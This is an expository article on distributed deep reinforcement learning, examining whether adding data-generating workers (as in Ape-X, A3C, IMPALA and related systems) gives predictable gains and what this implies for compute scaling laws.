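# Adding data-generating workers in deep reinforcement learning: how predictable the gains are and what they say about compute scaling

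## What does a data-generating worker do, and what would count as a predictable gain?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trying out actions and receiving rewards, rather than from examples of correct answers. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network this way. Developers used it for programs that reached superhuman scores on a range of Atari video games in 2015 and for the Go program AlphaGo a year later, and they now use it to improve language models. Learning this way takes a very large number of trials, so researchers usually run many copies of the task in parallel. A worker is a process, or a simulated copy, that acts in its own instance of the task and records what happens (papers also use "actor" or "parallel environment"). The workers send their records to the learner, a process that updates one shared network.

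In supervised learning, where a network trains on examples with known answers, engineers can forecast with some accuracy how performance will improve with more data and computation. In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) called it reasonable to hope that something similar holds for deep reinforcement learning, and they built a system, Ape-X, that ran hundreds of workers at once. Whether that hope is justified depends a good deal on what counts as a gain and what counts as predicting it.

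### Two workers in a corridor

A policy is a rule that, in each situation, picks an action or gives a probability for each available action. The environment is whatever responds to the action, such as a game, a physics simulator or a real robot's surroundings. After each action, the environment produces a new situation and a reward, a single number. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards are usually shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂ add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest average return.

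Two workers each move through their own copy of a corridor of four squares. An attempt starts on square 1. A step onto square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The workers step left or right at random because the network they share starts with an estimate of zero for every move. Worker A steps right from square 3 and records a transition, which consists of the situation (square 3), the action (right), the reward (1) and the next situation (square 4). Worker B steps right from square 2 and records (square 2, right, 0, square 3). Both records go into a shared store.

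The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future return for each pair of situation and action. When the learner draws a transition, it computes a target, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next situation, and moves the old estimate part of the way there (here, half). A's transition has the target 1 because the attempt is over, so the estimate for "right from square 3" goes from 0 to 0.5. B's transition then has the target 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for "right from square 2" goes from 0 to 0.225. The learner sends the new estimates to the workers, which now step right on those squares whenever they follow the estimates. If the learner had drawn B's transition first, the target would have been 0 and the estimate for "right from square 2" would have stayed at 0. Drawing B's transition again later would have raised it, which is one reason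 to keep transitions after their first use.

In a deep system, a neural network replaces the table of estimates, so an update for one square also changes the estimates for others. Otherwise the loop is the same. In the system of Horgan and colleagues, each worker fetched the learner's current network about every three seconds, used it to act, saved its transitions in a small local buffer and sent them off in batches.

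Q-learning can use B's transition even if a quite different policy produced it, because the target uses the best next action, not the one B took. Methods with this property are called off-policy. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's experience. They collect rollouts (unbroken runs of transitions from one worker), update the network, and throw the rollouts away. An off-policy learner keeps past transitions in a replay memory and samples them at random or by some priority. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual replay memory, which has a fixed size, often a million transitions, and overwrites the oldest transition with each new one.

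A learner usually averages each network update over a batch of transitions, and the batch size is the number of transitions in that batch. In on-policy training, the workers may collect more than one batch at a time. If 256 workers each record a rollout of 16 transitions, they collect 4,096 in total. A learner that splits these into four minibatches makes four updates with a batch size of 1,024.

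The replay ratio is the average number of times the learner trains on each transition collected. If the learner in the corridor draws three times from its two transitions, the ratio is 1.5. The term is also often used for the number of updates per transition, as in the work of Fedus and colleagues. On that count, DQN, the Atari program of 2015, has a ratio of 0.25, or one update for every four steps. Multiplying this ratio by the batch size gives the average number of times the learner trains on each transition, which is eight for batches of 32. Four or more updates per step are now common among the strongest agents, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), so learners today may reuse data far more heavily than DQN did.

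### What "more workers help" can mean

Suppose one worker collects 1,000 transitions a second and a game takes 10 million transitions to learn. That worker alone needs 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. Ten workers need 1,000 seconds, provided the learner keeps up. This is a tenfold speed-up, with the same training and the same final policy.

Alternatively, the ten workers could run for the full three hours and collect 100 million transitions, and their final score would probably be higher. That alone would not show that ten workers can learn anything one worker could not, because one worker might have reached the same score a day later.

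The strongest claim is that adding workers raises the final score, so that a run with ten workers levels off higher than a run with one. This is possible in principle because ten workers can behave differently from one another, some following the current estimates closely and some acting nearly at random, and so reach parts of a game that a single worker would hardly ever visit. To show it, though, researchers have to continue both runs until the scores stop rising. A chart of score against hours that ends while the curves are still climbing is compatible with all of these effects.

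Workers, data and compute are also easy to confuse. Two lines of arithmetic keep them apart:

transitions collected = workers × transitions per worker per second × seconds

learner's operations = transitions collected × replay ratio × operations per transition trained on

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). It includes the learner's operations and those of the workers, which run the network to choose their actions. Multiplying the workers by ten while the learner is already running at full speed produces ten times the data, cuts the replay ratio to a tenth, and leaves the learner's compute unchanged. Ape-X's learner, for example, made the same number of updates however many workers fed it. In the main Atari runs, it trained on about 9,700 transitions a second while the workers collected about 12,500,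 a replay ratio of just under 0.8. Keeping the replay ratio constant with ten times the workers would require the learner to do ten times the work. A network that needs twice as many operations per transition doubles the learner's compute even with no extra workers. Results from adding workers are therefore evidence about compute scaling only where the learner's work also grew.

### The standard set by supervised learning

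The best-known laws that relate performance to scale describe language models. Such a model trains by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) of existing text, and its loss, the cross-entropy, measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L fell as a power of the training compute C:

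L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how one cuts it into tokens. One doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966. A model with a loss of 3.00 would come down to 2.90. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would bring it to 2.12, and halving the loss takes twenty doublings, a factor of about a million. The gains are small and get more expensive, but one can compute them beforehand. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, on the condition that the network and the stock of text grew together with it.

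Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between a larger network and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted, among other things, the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no amount of scaling removes. The other two terms are the penalties for a network of finite size and for a finite amount of training. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so within a given budget a larger network means less text. Their answer was that both should grow in about equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute: when the budget doubles, the network and the text each grow by a factor of about 1.4. Kaplan's group had recommended something quite different. For a tenfold budget they would have made the network 5.5 times larger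 and the text only 1.8 times, against about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann's group traced part of the disagreement to the fact that the earlier study had used one training length and one learning-rate schedule for all its models.

These scaling laws are now several years old, and researchers treat them as useful but imperfect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that practitioners can still rely on the 2022 prescriptions, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

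### Three grades of predictability

A "predictable" gain can mean three things. The weakest claim is that every increase in workers or compute raises the score, without specifying by how much. A stronger claim is that a formula fits the results, passing close to all the measured points. The strongest is that the formula passes an extrapolation test, in which researchers fit it only to small runs and compare its forecast for a larger run with the score that run achieves.

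A formula can fit the existing results perfectly and still be useless for forecasting. If 100, 200 and 400 workers reach scores of 10, 20 and 30, the formula "ten points more per doubling" passes exactly through all three points, but so does an S-shaped curve that levels off at 40. For 6,400 workers, the doubling formula predicts a score of 70 and the S-shaped curve just under 40. Only a larger run can show which is right, and 800 workers might not be enough, because the two forecasts there are 40 and 36 and the results of repeated runs vary so much in reinforcement learning.

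The supervised scaling laws should be held to the same standard, because they are less secure than their reputation suggests. Kaplan's formula fit very well, but the advice on network size that came with it did badly. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the sizes that the two studies recommended for 10²¹ FLOPs, and their own did clearly better. They then tested their advice with far more compute. Their rules implied that Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for the nearly 6 × 10²³ FLOPs used to train it, so they trained Chinchilla with the same compute but 70 billion parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

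Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, argue that a scaling law is valuable mainly for its predictive power, and that neither Kaplan's group (2020) nor Hoffmann's (2022) validated its predictions at larger scale. The criticism seems fair to Kaplan's group but is too harsh on Hoffmann's, though partly right. The Chinchilla run tested a recommendation well beyond the small runs, but it compared only two sizes. It shows that 70 billion parameters beat 280 billion at that budget, but not whether 70 billion was best. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser from Gopher, which accounts for some of the difference.

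*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the 2022 formula forecasts the loss on two large collections of runs. The average error was about 0.8% within the range of the fit. For models larger and trained for longer than any in the fit, the error was 2.5% in one collection and 5.2% in the other, and it grew to between 10% and 15% when the formula was fitted only to the runs that used the least compute. Under Kaplan's exponent, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, so a 5% error is larger than the improvement from a doubling. Gains in reinforcement learning can therefore count as predictable if forecasts of them come close to this accuracy.

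### Why reinforcement learning may behave differently

A reinforcement learner trains on data that its own policy produces, whereas a language model's training text stays the same throughout training. In the corridor, once the policy favors stepping right, the workers soon stop recording steps to the left. An extra worker therefore contributes different data late in training than at the start, and a policy that settles early on poor actions keeps collecting data that reflect them. Zheng and colleagues give this dependence of the data on the policy as their main reason to suspect that reinforcement learning follows laws of its own.

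They also point to the reward. Cross-entropy has a definite meaning in information theory, whereas designers often pick rewards by rule of thumb, and the average return need not rise smoothly as the policy improves. If the corridor were lengthened to twenty steps and any wrong step ended the attempt, a policy that had mastered nineteen steps but always failed at the last would earn nothing, the same as a policy that always failed at the first. A formula fitted to returns would have only zeros to work with until the reward suddenly appeared.

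Exploration, the search for rewards that workers have not yet found, can also fail altogether. Workers that move at random get through the twenty-step corridor about once in a million attempts. At one attempt per second, one worker would need twelve days on average to reach the reward, and a thousand workers would need about seventeen minutes. If the corridor had forty steps, the thousand workers would need about 35 years.

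Something like this happens in real games. Fedus and colleagues trained an agent called Rainbow on 14 Atari games with a replay memory of 10 million transitions, and cut the age of the oldest data in it from 2.5 million learner updates to 250,000. Adding workers has much the same effect, since they fill a memory of a given size faster. Scores rose on most of the games but dropped sharply on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, and the median gain over the standard agent shrank from 28.7% to 18.3%. An agent that learned only from its newest policies did not seem to find the rare rewards. Interconnects' commentary *Scaling laws for robotics & RL* concludes that exploration, along with environment design and generalization, is the central problem of the field and that scale will not solve it. That is plainly right for the forty-step corridor, but a thousand workers are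 enough for the twenty-step one, and nobody can tell from a score of zero which corridor the workers are in.

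## What happened when the Ape-X experiment raised the number of workers from 8 to 256?

In Ape-X, Horgan and colleagues split only data collection among many workers and ran the updates on a single GPU, whereas deep learning is usually scaled by splitting the calculation of each update among machines. Their experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of how more data affects a learner that runs at a fixed speed.

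### How a step in a game becomes a network update

The main tasks were Atari games, and each worker occupied one CPU core. The game repeated every action for four frames (screen images), so one transition covered four frames.

A worker picks the action with the highest estimate most of the time, and with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Single-worker agents such as DQN start with a high ε and lower it during training. In Ape-X, each worker has its own ε and keeps it throughout. Worker number i out of N, counting from zero, uses

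ε = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1))

With eight workers, the exponents run from 1 to 8, so the first worker acts at random on 40% of its steps, the second on 16%, the third on 6.4%, and the last on 0.07%, or about once in 1,500 steps. With 256 workers, the range is the same but the values of ε within it are more closely spaced. A worker with a low ε gets far into a game because it seldom makes a random blunder, while one with a high ε keeps trying moves that currently have low estimated values.

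Transitions in Ape-X also look further ahead than those in the corridor example. There, worker B's step from square 2 taught the learner nothing until the estimate for square 3 had risen. Ape-X uses the actual rewards of three steps and only then falls back on an estimate:

target = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ × (best estimate three steps later)

If B had stepped right again, its record would have held the target 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 immediately. Reward information reaches earlier states faster this way.

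The worker then gives each transition a priority equal to the size of the gap between the old estimate and the target. The learner draws transitions with a probability proportional to the gap raised to the power 0.6, so it draws one with a gap of 1 about four times as often as one with a gap of 0.1. The earlier single-machine version of prioritized replay gave each new transition the highest priority seen so far until the learner had drawn it once. With hundreds of workers, new transitions would arrive faster than the learner could process them, and it would train on little but the newest ones. Ape-X avoids this by having the workers calculate the first priority from estimates they already need for choosing their actions.

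The learner draws batches of 512 from the workers' shared replay memory, makes about 19 updates a second, and writes new priorities for the transitions it has just used. Every 100 updates, the system deletes the oldest transitions to bring the memory back to its limit. The workers never wait for the learner and the learner hardly ever waits for them, so the replay ratio depends on how fast the machines run. Horgan and colleagues warn that judging results by the amount of data alone, or by the number of updates alone, can be misleading.

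### Why 434% against 223% is not a scaling curve

The best-known Ape-X result comes from a run with 360 workers on each of 57 games for five days. Researchers scale each game's score so that random play is 0% and a human expert's average is 100%, then take the median over the games. Ape-X reached 434%. The best earlier agent to use the same settings for every game was Rainbow (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), which combined six improvements to DQN and reached 223%. When the evaluation started from positions taken from human games, which is harder, Ape-X reached 358% and Rainbow 153%.

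Ape-X used 114 times as much data as Rainbow (22.8 billion frames per game against 200 million) and scored not quite twice as high. These two results don't show how score scales with data alone, because the learner's work and the algorithm also differed. Over five days the Ape-X learner trained on roughly 4.2 billion transitions, against about 400 million for Rainbow. It did this in fewer updates (about 8 million against 12.5 million) because each batch was 16 times larger. Ape-X also kept only four of Rainbow's six improvements. Hessel and colleagues had called comparisons across such different hardware "non-trivial" and left questions of scale to later work.

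The algorithm matters a great deal at a fixed amount of data. DQN scored 79% from 200 million frames, while Rainbow scored 223% from the same number. UNREAL, which ran on 16 CPU cores, reached 331% from 250 million frames, although its developers tuned its settings for each game. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), a modified Rainbow reached 205.7% on 53 games with 10 million frames. The original Rainbow had reached an estimated 70% after 10 million frames and 231% after 200 million. A line fitted through all these scores would mostly reflect differences between algorithms. Algorithm changes still brought large gains after Ape-X. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski and colleagues (2019) quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 games by using the same kind of distributed replay to train a network with its own memory.

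Ape-X also looks wasteful compared with Rainbow when score is plotted against frames, but fast when it is plotted against hours. Ape-X reached 200 million frames, the length of Rainbow's entire training run, in little more than an hour. By then its learner had made about 76,000 updates, compared with 12.5 million for Rainbow.

The median over 57 games is the score of the 29th-ranked game, so it also doesn't show how low the worst scores are. Even with 360 workers, Ape-X scored −0.6 on Pitfall and about 50 on Private Eye, where rewards are rare. Its Private Eye score rose to 865 when evaluation started from positions taken from human play, which suggests that reaching the rewards was part of the difficulty.

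### From 8 workers to 256

Horgan and colleagues tested the effect of the number of workers in a separate, smaller experiment. They trained Ape-X with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 workers for 35 hours each on six games, including Beam Rider, Demon Attack, Kung Fu Master and Ms. Pacman. Every run used a replay memory of 1 million transitions and the same network, update rule and learner speed.

The Ape-X researchers report that performance "consistently improved" with each increase, and they were surprised that it improved so much when only the supply of data had changed. In the main run, each worker produced about 139 frames a second, or about 35 transitions. The table compares this rate with the learner's 9,700 transitions a second, on the assumption that each worker maintains it regardless of how many others are running.

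| Workers | Transitions collected per second | Replay ratio | Time to refill the memory | Transitions collected in 35 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 280 | 35 | 60 minutes | 35 million |
| 16 | 560 | 17 | 30 minutes | 70 million |
| 32 | 1,100 | 8.7 | 15 minutes | 140 million |
| 64 | 2,200 | 4.4 | 7.5 minutes | 280 million |
| 128 | 4,400 | 2.2 | 3.7 minutes | 560 million |
| 256 | 8,900 | 1.1 | 1.9 minutes | 1.1 billion |

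The assumption holds up well. Horgan and colleagues show in their appendix that the rate of data collection grew linearly as the number of workers rose from 8 to 256. With 256 workers they measured about 37,000 frames a second, or about 145 per worker, which is slightly above the table's figure.

The learner trained on each transition 35 times on average with 8 workers and about once with 256. The standard setting in DQN and Rainbow is eight times, which Ape-X reaches at around 32 workers. The runs with the fewest workers were therefore short of data by the usual standard, while those with the most had more than the learner could use. If the learner sampled transitions uniformly, the chance that it never trained on a given one would be about e^−r, where r is the replay ratio. That chance is practically zero with 8 workers, about one third with 256 and 58% with 512. Beyond a few hundred workers,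 adding more mainly gives the learner fresher data and a wider choice of what to train on.

Raising the number of workers from 8 to 256 increased the data 32-fold but, on a rough count, increased the arithmetic done by the network by only about 18%. The learner needs the equivalent of five passes through the network for each transition it trains on: three to compute the estimate and the target, and a backward pass that takes about as much arithmetic as two more. A worker needs one pass for each transition it collects. This count leaves out the computation needed to run the games, which the extra CPU cores handle. A supervised scaling law has compute on its horizontal axis, and the six runs would have nearly the same position on that axis.

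Horgan and colleagues published the results as learning curves, with no table of final scores for each number of workers and no fitted formula. They claim that more workers did better, which is the weakest of the three grades of predictability. That claim doesn't establish whether each doubling brought the same gain.

Some indirect evidence points to shrinking gains. In other runs of their Rainbow experiment, Fedus and colleagues kept the memory at 1 million transitions and the number of updates fixed, much as in Ape-X, and varied how much new data arrived between updates. The standard agent trained on each transition eight times. The median score was 56.8% lower when the agent trained on each transition 80 times, and 16.9% higher when it did so only 0.8 times. Roughly speaking, the first tenfold increase in data more than doubled the score, and the next added about a sixth. If Ape-X followed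 the same pattern, a large part of its gain would have come by 32 workers. But Rainbow collected its data with a single worker and trained on much smaller batches, so these results only suggest that the gains in Ape-X shrank.

The same study shows that the benefit depends on the algorithm. Making the replay memory ten times larger without making its data older takes ten times as much new data per update. That change gave Rainbow its 18.3% gain but lowered plain DQN's performance by 0.4%. Fedus and colleagues then added and removed Rainbow's components one at a time and found that an agent benefited from a larger memory only if it used multi-step targets, as Ape-X does. Running the worker experiment with the 2015 DQN might therefore have suggested that extra data don't help.

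Horgan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, on simulated bodies instead of video games. A robot arm had to bring a ball to a given place, and a humanoid figure had to stand, walk and run. The actions are continuous forces rather than button presses, so one network picks the action and another rates it. They used 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 workers. With 64 workers, the system collected about 14,000 transitions a second and trained on about 22,000, a replay ratio of 1.6. If each worker collected data at a constant rate, the ratio with 2 workers would have been about 50, so the experiment covers much the same range as the Atari one. More workers again solved the tasks faster and more reliably, and the system outperformed a standard single-worker agent that had trained more than ten times as long. This makes it less likely that the Atari result was due to the choice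 of six games, though four more tasks is not many.

### Do the controls explain the gain?

Horgan and colleagues think that extra workers improve exploration and reduce overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of the few transitions it has seen. In their account, a policy often gets stuck in a way of playing that is better than any slight variation of it but worse than some very different strategy. Many workers with different exploration rates are more likely to find that strategy, and prioritized sampling then concentrates the learner's training on it.

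"Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay" tests two simpler explanations, one of which is that more workers keep the data fresher. Eight workers take an hour to refill the memory and 256 take less than two minutes, so with 256 the learner always trains on data from policies very close to the current one. In a test of whether this was enough, 32 workers stored every transition eight times. The memory then turned over as fast as with 256 workers, but it held only 125,000 distinct transitions. The 32 workers did not match the 256, and the extra copies sometimes made the result worse.

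This rules out freshness as the whole explanation but leaves it as a possible part. The control changed two things at once, because it made the data fresher and cut their variety to an eighth, and the loss of variety could have hidden a real benefit. The difficulty is built into a memory of fixed size, since

memory size = age of the oldest transition (in updates) × transitions collected per update

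When the memory size is fixed, generating more data also makes the data in memory younger, so the two effects can't be separated. Horgan and colleagues therefore also varied the memory size, from 250,000 to 2 million transitions, with 256 workers. The larger memories, which hold older data, did slightly better on most games. This is evidence against fresher data as the explanation for the gains, but each curve came from a single run, and on one game training with the smallest memory failed completely.

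The other simple explanation is the spread of exploration rates. Horgan and colleagues compared the full range of ε with a set of only six values, in runs with 64 and 128 workers. The full range did slightly better overall, but they judged it not essential. They did not report a run in which all workers shared one rate, so the comparison shows that a fine gradation of rates matters little but doesn't settle whether variety matters. The runs with simulated bodies are more informative. In those, the system added random noise of the same strength to every action instead of varying the rate across workers, and extra workers still helped.

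Horgan and colleagues concluded from these results that the gain came substantially from gathering more data, which improved exploration and reduced overfitting. The evidence seems to me to support the role of more data, although they ruled out two rival explanations separately but not in combination. The role of exploration and overfitting is a guess, because they measured neither. They could have measured exploration by counting the situations the workers reached, and overfitting by comparing the network's errors on new transitions with its errors on ones it had already trained on. Fedus and colleagues add a further complication, which is that adding workers to a distributed agent also makes the transitions in the memory less correlated, because they come from many separate games.

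If the runs with few workers did worse because of overfitting, the remedy is a lower replay ratio, and the benefit of extra workers should fade once the learner trains on each transition about once. If they did worse because of poor exploration, extra workers should keep helping well past that point, especially in games where rewards are rare. One clean test would be to let 8 workers run 32 times as long with a learner 32 times slower. This would match the 256-worker run in data, updates and replay ratio, so only the number of simultaneous workers would differ. The test would take about 47 days per game, and Horgan and colleagues did not run one like it.

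### What the experiment could not forecast

The learner's batch size also favored runs with many workers, even though its speed was constant. Horgan and colleagues tried batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and found that larger batches helped significantly when there were many workers, with clear benefits up to 512. So the system needed both extra workers and a learner that trained on about twenty times as many transitions per second as Rainbow's. Such a learner is oversized for 8 workers. With batches of 32, the gains from 8 to 256 workers might well have been smaller. Tuning the batch size separately for each number of workers might also have improved the runs with few workers and narrowed the gap.

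Prioritized sampling mattered less than the method's name suggests. Horgan and colleagues compared it with uniform sampling on nine games, with 32 to 256 workers, using the better of two learning rates for each. Both versions improved as workers were added, and with 256 workers the prioritized version matched or beat the uniform one on seven of the nine games.

Horgan and colleagues fitted no formula to their results, but they could have fitted one to the runs with 8 to 128 workers and used it to forecast the scores with 256. The 360-worker run would have been a second, slightly harder test, but it had a memory twice as large, so its scores do not extend the series. Even with the same memory, it would have tested the formula only half a doubling beyond 256 workers.

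## Do more workers improve the final result or only shorten the training?

Between 2015 and 2020, several teams besides the one behind Ape-X spread reinforcement learning over many processors, and most of them reported large gains. The figures are hard to compare because some measure transitions processed per second, others the hours needed to reach a given score, and a few the score reached from a given number of transitions. Only the last measure can show whether extra workers make each transition more useful.

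### Speed-up and parallel efficiency

The arithmetic is easiest to follow where the environment is slow. In active flow control, a policy learns to influence a moving fluid, and every transition requires a physics simulation. Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach*, proposed running several simulations side by side, because the simulation and not the training of the network limited the speed. Suppose that such a training run takes 300 hours with one environment and 30 hours with 12. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one, and the parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of workers grew:

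speed-up = 300 / 30 = 10

parallel efficiency = 10 / 12 = 83%

At 100% efficiency the run would take 25 hours, so overheads add five hours. *Optimal Parallelization Strategies for Active Flow Control* (Jia and Xu, 2024) identifies data movement as a critical overhead when several environments run at once.

Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, can be used to forecast speed-ups from such a loss. If a fraction s of the single-worker run can't be split up, N workers give a speed-up of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). The two training times in the example fit an s of about 1.8%, or 5.5 hours. On that basis, 100 environments would give a speed-up of about 36, and no number of environments could give more than 55. The forecast assumes that the indivisible part stays at 5.5 hours, which is doubtful because data traffic may well grow with the number of environments.

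Adding environments can shorten training without changing what the learner learns from. Suppose the learner updates the network after every 20 attempts. Whether one environment runs all 20 or ten environments run them in two rounds, every attempt uses the same network, so the learner gets equivalent data and ten environments can give a full tenfold speed-up. This works whenever the number of environments divides 20. Eight environments need three rounds, which gives a speed-up of 6.7 instead of 8. Forty environments start all their attempts before the first update, so half the data come from a network that is one update out of date when the learner uses them. *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) describes this pattern in Rabault and Kuhnle's results. Scaling was perfect when the number of environments divided the number of attempts per update. With more environments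 than that, the learning curve rose in steps, but neither the learning nor the overall speed-up suffered.

### How long a system takes to reach a given score

In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) built Gorila, a distributed version of DQN with 100 bundles. Each bundle had its own worker, replay memory and learner, and the learners sent their proposed changes to a central copy of the network. On 38 of 49 Atari games, Gorila passed DQN's best score within 36 hours, whereas DQN had trained for 12 to 14 days on one GPU. Nair and colleagues reported a roughly tenfold speedup on most games. They never varied the number of bundles, so the experiment doesn't show how the gain changes with that number. Gorila also differed from DQN in its hardware and update rule. It beat DQN on 41 games when evaluation started from positions taken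 from human play, but on only 31 from the ordinary start.

Ape-X and its successor R2D2 later returned to a single learner, as *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (2024) recounts.

In A3C, the next well-known system, every worker instead did its own learning. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran up to 16 threads on one machine without a GPU. Each thread played its own copy of the game, calculated updates from its latest transitions and applied them to a shared network without waiting for the others. A3C used no replay memory because the threads were in different parts of the game, which made their data varied enough to keep learning stable.

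Mnih and colleagues measured the time to reach a fixed reference score on seven Atari games and averaged the speed-ups. A3C's speed-up was 2.1 with two threads, 3.7 with four, 6.9 with eight and 12.5 with sixteen, an efficiency of 78%. One-step Q-learning, the method in the corridor example, reached 24.1 with sixteen threads, an efficiency of 151%, which faster data collection alone can't explain. With more threads, the one-step methods often needed fewer transitions to reach the same score, which Mnih and colleagues attribute to a reduction in the bias of one-step targets. A speed-up to a fixed score therefore combines faster collection with any change in how much the learner improves per transition.

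*Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-critic* (2020), a theoretical analysis of A3C, isolates the second factor by ignoring wall-clock time. It defines speed-up as the number of transitions a single worker needs, divided by the number each of N workers needs. If one worker needs 16 million and sixteen workers need 1 million each, the speed-up is 16. If they need 2 million each, it is 8. The paper calls speed-up "linear" if it grows in proportion to N, so a system whose speed-up is always half the number of workers still counts as linear.

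Experimental papers also use "linear" loosely. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reported linear speed-up on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. The method makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, runs each copy through whole attempts, and moves the original parameters toward the alterations that earned the highest returns. Because the workers know one another's random seeds, each sends only its return, a single number, while workers in other methods send a whole set of proposed changes to the network. The humanoid reached the target score in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in about 10 minutes on 1,440. That is 66 times faster on 80 times the cores, an efficiency of about 83%, though both times are rounded.

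Evolution strategies is easy to run in parallel, but it needed three to ten times as many frames as A3C to match its scores on most Atari games. Salimans and colleagues trained it on a billion frames per game, which took about an hour on 720 processors, and it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. The total computation was about the same as A3C's despite the extra frames, because the method needs no backward pass through the network.

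OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had the lowest efficiency of these cases but is probably the most informative. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports small-scale tests of batch size, which must grow to use the data from extra workers if the learner keeps updating at the same rate. A batch of 983,000 time steps reached the same skill ratings about 2.5 times sooner than one of 123,000. Because the batch was eight times larger, the efficiency was about 31%, and the same skill took roughly three times as much data. The OpenAI team did not retune the learning rate for each batch size and tested only the early part of training, so a better-tuned large batch might have done better. Even so, they estimated that their two-month training run would have taken five months with the smaller batch.

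### Learning from workers that are out of date

When the workers and the learner run at the same time, the workers act with an outdated copy of the learner's network. This policy lag matters little to an off-policy method like Q-learning but can seriously harm an on-policy method. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) had workers send whole rollouts to a GPU learner and corrected for the lag with a method called V-trace.

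V-trace needs two probabilities for each recorded action: the one the worker's old policy gave it, μ, and the one the learner's current policy gives it, π. The ratio π/μ, capped at 1, is the weight w of that step. Let V be the network's estimate of the future return from a situation, and let d be the surprise at each step, which is the reward plus γ times V of the next situation, minus V of the present one. The target for the first situation is then

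V(x₀) + w₀d₀ + γw₀w₁d₁ + γ²w₀w₁w₂d₂ + …

The full method allows a separate cap for each of w's two roles here, but Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues set both caps to 1 in these tests.

In the corridor, suppose that the worker's old policy steps left or right with equal probability, while the learner's current policy steps right 90% of the time. V is 0.8 on square 3 and 0.6 on square 2. The worker steps left from square 3 and then right again, with no reward. Without a correction, the target for square 3 after these two steps is 0.9² × 0.8, or 0.65, which lowers the estimate because of a mistake the current policy rarely makes. V-trace gives the step to the left a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so its surprise of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.26 changes the target by only −0.052. The step to the right has a ratio of 1.8, which the cap reduces to 1, and a surprise of 0.12. After discounting and multiplying by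 the first step's weight, it adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.022. The target is then 0.77, so the estimate hardly moves. The cap keeps rare actions with very high ratios from dominating the target, but it also biases the estimates, which converge to the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues tested the V-trace correction on five tasks in a 3D world. Compared with no correction, it raised the average return from 94.9 to 229.2 on a goal-finding task and from 5.0 to 31.3 in a game of laser tag. A simpler correction that weights only the policy update did slightly better than V-trace on two of the five tasks, so the evidence for using the full formula is weaker than the evidence for using some correction.

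With the lag under control, adding hardware sped up training without changing what the system learned. On a set of 30 tasks, eight learner GPUs processed 210,000 frames a second, seven times the 30,000 that one processed. In one of the cleaner results of the period, a single agent trained on all 30 tasks for the same number of steps averaged 49.1% of human performance with eight learners and 49.4% with one.

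### The same data from more workers

Stooke and Abbeel (2018), in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to a controlled test of the number of workers. They ran between 8 and 512 simulated copies of Atari games, plotted scores against the total number of transitions, and kept each algorithm's usual replay ratio. Some runs failed at the start because all the copies began in the same position and produced nearly the same data. They fixed this by starting each copy with a random number of random actions.

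After that, most curves nearly coincided. A2C, a version of A3C in which the workers move in step, learned slightly less per transition as the number of copies rose from 16 to 512. PPO, another on-policy method, still learned successfully with 512 copies. Stooke and Abbeel conclude that scaled versions tend to match the originals, but their summary over 49 games is more mixed. With 128 copies, the median score fell from 65% of human performance to 48% for A2C and from 120% to 97% for PPO. The mean score, which a few very high scores can dominate, rose about threefold for both.

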